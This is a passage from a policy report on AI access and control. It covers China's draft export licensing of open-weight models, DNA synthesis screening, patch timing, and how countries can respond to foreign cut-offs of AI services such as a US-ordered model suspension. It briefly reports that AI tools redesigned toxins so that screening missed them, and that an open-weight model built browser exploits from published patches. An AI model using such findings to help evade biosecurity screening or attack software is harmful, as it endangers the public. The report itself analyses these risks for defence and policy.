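| As a new open-source release | A licence, which officials would grant automatically |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | A licence, possibly automatic |
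| As a local installation abroad | A licence |

The controls would not cover technology that is already public through an open-source release or a published paper, so people could still download existing Kimi or GLM models. According to EconoTimes, Chinese laboratories asked whether the rules cover the common practice of training or running models on servers that foreign companies own abroad.

Officials had apparently considered something stricter than the eventual draft. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes earlier talks between the ministry and AI companies about limiting foreign downloads of weights while still letting foreigners use the models as a service. Wagner and Lindblad (2026), in *AI Safety in China*, called the draft "not the end of open weight".

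Beijing has reasons to keep allowing open releases. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*, these releases let developers around the world improve Chinese models, which partly offsets American chip controls. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers that officials didn't see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

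An automatic licence wouldn't stop a release, but the developer would have to tell the government about it. If a future model alarmed officials, they would already have a procedure and could stop making approval automatic. They would have to do so before the release, since they couldn't recall the weights afterwards.

The registration duty is lighter than a licence. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must state who will receive it, what it is for and roughly how much it is worth. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

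DeepSeek and MiniMax both completed registration within about a week. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on October 23 that its registration covered the open release and overseas licensing of some recent and forthcoming models. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models. Registration therefore didn't open a new market. It also isn't evidence that officials had found the models safe.

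Comments on the draft were due by November 15. As of October 28, the ministry had not published a revised draft or a final list. The duty to register lasts until a final list takes effect.

China's approach is almost the reverse of the American one. The US government cut off access to a running model in June and tightened its controls on hardware in November. The Chinese government wants to control transfers of the technology while Chinese companies continue to sell access to it.

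### Do open weights make control of access pointless?

Alexander, whom Ansari cites, argues that highly capable open-weight models make governing AI through a few companies with computing power partly obsolete, because people no longer have to go through a small number of cloud providers. The cost estimates above support this for small-scale misuse. Someone who needs a public model for a few days can rent one server or buy a desktop computer, and no company is likely to notice.

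Large-scale misuse is harder to hide than small-scale misuse, but control over rented chips is still much more useful for ending a known operation than for discovering one. Suppose fraudsters want to write ten million personal messages a day, each 500 tokens long. Generating text at DeepSeek's rate, they would need about 54 chips, or seven servers, which would cost about $82,000 a month. The company renting out the servers would know who was paying but could not detect the fraud from the bill. It could act only after a victim, a bank or the police had traced the messages to those servers.

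The argument also doesn't apply to the newest closed models during the months before an open-weight model matches them.

Ansari also cites Gomes, who warns that restricting open-weight models without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that offer capable open-weight systems. If the US government stopped Amazon from publishing its open-weight model Ergo, users could switch to one of these Chinese systems, and the government would lose whatever influence it had over Amazon's safeguards.

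Gomes's point applies most strongly to a restriction by one developer, or by one country with few leading open models. It applies less to Beijing, which could restrict all seven developers at once. Users would still have the old weights, but these would fall further behind each month unless developers elsewhere caught up. Washington and Beijing could achieve more by agreeing on limits for the most dangerous models than either could alone.

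CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* proposes judging each model separately, with stricter conditions for more advanced ones, and suggests that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. This would let a university study a model that is too dangerous to publish. But each verified user would hold a complete copy, and a single leak would make the model public, as happened with Meta's first Llama. It would be safer to let most researchers use such a model on the developer's servers, and to hand over the weights only when the research requires them.

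### Protection at the point of harm

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses, because they restrict access to something the attacker needs or protect something the attacker wants to damage. For example, someone following a model's instructions for making a virus may still have to order synthetic DNA. Many suppliers compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check the customer if they find a match.

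AI can also help attackers get past this check. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used AI tools to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that their DNA no longer resembled the originals. Screening software missed many of the new sequences, but after its makers updated it, the software caught on average 97% of those most likely to still work. The researchers worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

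The gaps between suppliers are probably a bigger problem than the remaining 3%. Members of the main industry group promise to screen orders, and they are usually said to have about 80% of the world's capacity. An attacker needs only one supplier in the other 20%, or could order harmless-looking fragments from several suppliers and join them together. A legal duty to screen would help with suppliers outside the group. Detecting split orders would require suppliers to compare orders, which raises the same privacy and competition concerns as comparing prompts across clouds.

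In cybersecurity, the most useful defence is to shorten the time between finding a flaw and repairing it on users' machines. The open-weight GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox from repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. If an attacker needs one day to turn a published repair into an attack, and users get the repair after 15 days, they are exposed for 14 days. If users get it after three days, they are exposed for only two, and the attacker has to work much faster to achieve the same result. Software makers can also keep a repair secret until they are ready to send it to everyone, though this is difficult for open-source projects that work in public.

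Hospitals and power companies often can't install updates this quickly, because they have to test them on equipment that must keep running. But they can separate old machines from the internet and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. CFG suggests that the agencies responsible for these sectors exchange information with AI security institutes. An institute that finds a new ability in an open-weight model could then warn hospitals, and hospitals could tell the institute which attacks to test for.

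Deepfakes are harder to stop because anyone can make them at home without ordering or breaking into anything. Most of the harm comes when someone shares the picture. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Many people may see a picture in that time, and some will save it. But the victim can request its removal without knowing which model produced it or where the weights came from.

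## What can countries do when others control their access?

Most countries have no company that makes frontier models and few of the chips that run them. They get the models and chips from abroad, mainly from the United States, so a foreign government can cut them off. In June 2026, an American export order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5, and customers in allied countries lost access the same evening.

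### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how ordinary commerce can give one state power over others. Companies build international networks because the networks are efficient. These tend to grow around a few hubs, since newcomers connect where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can see every inmate. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

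One of their two main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries the messages banks use to arrange payments. It sent its first message in 1977, and by 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with EU sanctions, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil.

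To watch other countries through a network or cut them off from it, a state needs the network to have a few hubs that are hard to avoid, legal power over those hubs, and institutions able to use that power. The oil market fails the first condition because it has too many sellers. In Farrell and Newman's account, the internet met all three conditions for surveillance, and American agencies could collect a great deal of traffic. It failed the third condition for cutting countries off, because the US government had no institutions for making internet companies shut them out.

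### How well does the theory fit AI?

AI services meet the first two conditions fairly well. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and produced all fifty top-ranked models. Okhodjaev, who writes about AI policy for institutions in Central Asia, cites a Federal Reserve comparison that gives the United States about 74% of AI supercomputer capacity, China 14% and the EU under 5%. The underlying data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. The largest Western developers and cloud platforms are American companies, and American law applies to them wherever their customers are.

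The United States only partly met the third condition in June. It had export laws and used them within a day, but Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. SWIFT can disconnect a named bank because every bank on the network has its own code. The June order had no list of targets at first, so it shut out Americans too.

The order also mostly affected countries that Washington had no quarrel with. Anthropic already barred users in China and Russia, so the only people there who lost Fable 5 were those who had got around the ban. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that attackers can still use open-weight models or false accounts, so a country can lose the best tools for defending itself while its enemies can still attack with nearly the same ones.

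SWIFT is so hard to leave because a bank that leaves by itself can't easily reach the banks that stay. AI models also lack this barrier. A hospital that switches from Claude to another model has to adapt its software and may get worse answers, but it doesn't need other hospitals to switch too.

The panopticon effect depends on what companies store. A US agency can seek a legal order for prompts that an American developer has stored, so storage rules meant to catch criminals also affect how much a government could read. Okhodjaev thinks this exposure deserves more attention than cut-offs, which are rare. A bank is exposed every day it sends customers' records to a foreign API.

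Chips fit the theory better than models do, because chips can't be downloaded. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, describes a small but growing body of research that finds the real concentration upstream of the models. But a ban on chip exports works slowly, since the chips a country already has keep running, while a provider can cut off API access the same day.

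### Three earlier cut-offs

Three disputes over Microsoft's cloud services in 2025 show how differently a cut-off can begin.

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's investigation of Israel. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, but did not say who made the decision to disconnect him. In October, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state.

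Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft. The EU sanctioned it on July 18, 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended its email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services within days, before the court ruled, and said it was talking to the EU about keeping them running. Nayara had meanwhile moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. So Europe can also cut off access to services, in this case through an American company in a country where EU law doesn't apply.

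Microsoft made the third cut-off without a government order. In August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. Microsoft reviewed its business records, without reading the unit's data, and found evidence for parts of the report. In September, it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. An Israeli official said this had not harmed the army's capabilities. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved its data and planned to use Amazon Web Services.

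In all three cases the customer quickly found or planned a substitute. But email and storage services differ little between companies, whereas a customer who loses access to the strongest model may find nothing as good.

### How did other countries respond to the June suspension?

The first responses to the shutdown were statements. The next day, Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported that Europeans were calling it a "wake-up call". French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

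European leaders then met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in France. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes attempts there to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced models. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the leaders didn't discuss the order itself and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model three months later, in September, as Euronews reported.

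Governments are also spending a lot of money on AI, but it's hard to connect much of it to the suspension:

- Britain has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. The £500 million investment phase of its Sovereign AI Unit began in April 2026, two months before the suspension.
- Britain's £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware came out in June 2026 and includes £750 million for a supercomputer. Officials must have begun work on a plan of that size well before June 12.
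- The EU's InvestAI programme, announced in February 2025, aims to raise €200 billion and build four or five data centres with about 100,000 chips each.
- The European Commission announced a technology sovereignty package at around the time of the suspension. It includes a proposed law to expand Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure.

The suspension may have made these programmes easier to defend, but it can't have caused most of them. The same is true in Asia. Before the suspension, Singapore had chosen to build its national model programme on Alibaba's Qwen models, and India had chosen to support Sarvam, a developer of models for Indian languages. Japan was also paying for some domestic models and computing power as a fallback.

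Some companies acted to keep open-weight models available as an alternative. In July, reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models prompted two public appeals. One was a letter from an association of small technology companies on behalf of 179 founders and firms, including the Swiss company Proton. The other, a joint statement by companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and the French developer Mistral, argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case in Washington that week.

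### What are the options?

The US government lifted the June order after 18 days, so a dependent country could treat it as a one-off and do nothing. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. If they are right, a country has six main options:

| Option | What it protects against | Chips | Newer versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic frontier model | Withdrawal by a foreign developer or government | Still imported | Under national control, while the money lasts |
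| Open-weight model on local machines | The same | Still imported, but existing ones keep working | Foreign developers must keep publishing them |
| Several suppliers | Trouble at one company | Still the suppliers' chips, mostly in the United States | Come from whichever supplier remains |
| Contractual guarantees | The supplier's own sudden decisions | No protection | Only while the law allows delivery |
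| Foreign closed model run locally | Data leaving the country and, if a national operator holds the weights, a remote shutdown | Still imported | The developer must deliver each one |
| Agreement between states | Sudden orders by the partner government | Can be included | Can be included |

A domestic frontier model would reduce a country's dependence on foreign developers more than any other option, but almost no country can afford one. The cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs another $3 billion to $5 billion. Even if the EU built five such clusters, they would have fewer chips in total than Colossus 2, a single American data centre with about 550,000.

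National AI projects would still rely on foreign chips, and often on foreign partners. About 70% of the projects in an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Replacing American chips later would be difficult even if another country made good ones. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that switching can mean rewriting software and retraining engineers.

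A country can build a more modest national model for less than $10 million by fine-tuning a foreign open-weight model for local languages. The result can fill gaps that the big developers ignore, but every major improvement depends on another developer's next release.

**Open weights.** If a country stores a model's weights and has machines to run them, an order from abroad can't cut off its access. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model it released in July 2026. At $2 an hour per chip, 64 chips would cost about $93,000 a month, which even a small government could afford. Serving a whole civil service would cost more. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for government and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

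The fallback is weaker in cybersecurity. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a 32-step exercise in a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest of them finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models. But much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts or reviewing code, doesn't need the strongest model.

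Open weights also leave a country dependent on China for updates, and Beijing has proposed export licences for its strongest models. Okhodjaev adds that users can't fully check what a model's developer trained it to do. A Chinese model is also a legal risk for a bank that worries about American sanctions. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the model files, because a download site or hosting service can cut them off just as an API provider can.

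A second supplier helps if the problem is limited to one company. But in late June, OpenAI was restricting GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, so a European bank that had lost access to Fable 5 couldn't switch to GPT-5.6, though it could still use older models from both companies. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, plus an open-weight fallback that the organisation regularly practises switching to. In a June memorandum, the US president similarly told national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

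A contract can secure notice, a refund or help with moving to another supplier, but it can't authorise a company to break the law. In April 2025, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. That promise would help a lot in a dispute that lasted months, but a lawsuit wouldn't have kept Fable 5 online on the evening of June 12. Contracts are most useful in cases like Nayara's, where the customer can argue that no law required the supplier to cut off service.

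**Local operation.** If an American company runs a model in Frankfurt, the data may stay in Germany, but the company is still subject to American orders. In June, customers of the big cloud platforms lost Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else, because it was Anthropic that had to comply. A German operator with its own copy of the weights would be much safer from a sudden shutdown, as the Pentagon was with its copy of Claude. But few developers would give their most valuable files to a foreign operator, the United States might require a licence, and the copy would fall behind within months if updates stopped.

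**Agreements between states.** Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies, and exemptions for allies. Such agreements are the only option that deals directly with the cause of the June shutdown. They wouldn't stop a company from enforcing its own terms, as Microsoft did in Israel. The other state might also break its promise in a crisis, which is why Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington.

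Smaller countries have some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the world's leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs, Farrell and Newman argue that the United States now faces other powers with chokepoints of their own. But threatening to use a chokepoint is risky. If the Netherlands withheld ASML's machines, the world would make fewer chips, and Dutch companies would also have to compete for them.

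For most countries, the best value is probably an agreement about access combined with an open-weight model that can run on domestic machines as a fallback. The fallback makes the agreement less critical, because a country that can manage for a few weeks without American models is harder to pressure.

### Does using a chokepoint weaken it?

Farrell and Newman expected states to look for ways to avoid a powerful state's hubs once it began to exploit them. When the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018, China became more determined to make its own chips. Farrell and Newman thought the greatest danger to American power was that allies would leave, because Europeans control important hubs themselves and could credibly build alternatives.

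Several commentators think this has begun with AI. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote after the suspension that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicted that countries might turn to Chinese AI.

Adoption figures don't settle the matter. RUSI reports that Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face. In a survey of start-ups backed by the American investor Y Combinator, nearly half of respondents ran most of their work on open-weight models. But an association that campaigns for open weights published the survey, and many of these start-ups are American. Neither figure compares use before and after June, and lower prices could explain both.

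A better test would compare American and foreign customers. Both groups lost Fable 5 for the same length of time, but only the foreign customers learned that they could lose access because of their nationality. If their spending on American models then grew more slowly than Americans' spending, the order itself would be a likely reason.

Even that test could miss a large effect, because a customer can become less dependent without leaving. Suppose an American model is worth $1 million a year more to a French company than the best open-weight one. A sudden cut-off would cost the company $3 million without a fallback, but only $500,000 with one that costs $100,000 a year to maintain. If the chance of a cut-off is 10% each year, the fallback reduces the expected annual loss from $300,000 to $50,000, so it is worth buying. The company keeps paying for the American model and the sales figures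 don't change, but the threat of a cut-off is weaker because it would cost the company one-sixth as much.

Complete replacement usually takes much longer. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, and Galileo, Europe's own satellite navigation system, began offering its first services in 2016. A company can switch to an open-weight model within weeks, but a country that wants its own frontier models and chips may need as long as Europe took to build Galileo. Until then, as Woodward and Rogoyski argue, even a control that eventually fails can do real harm to the countries it shuts out.
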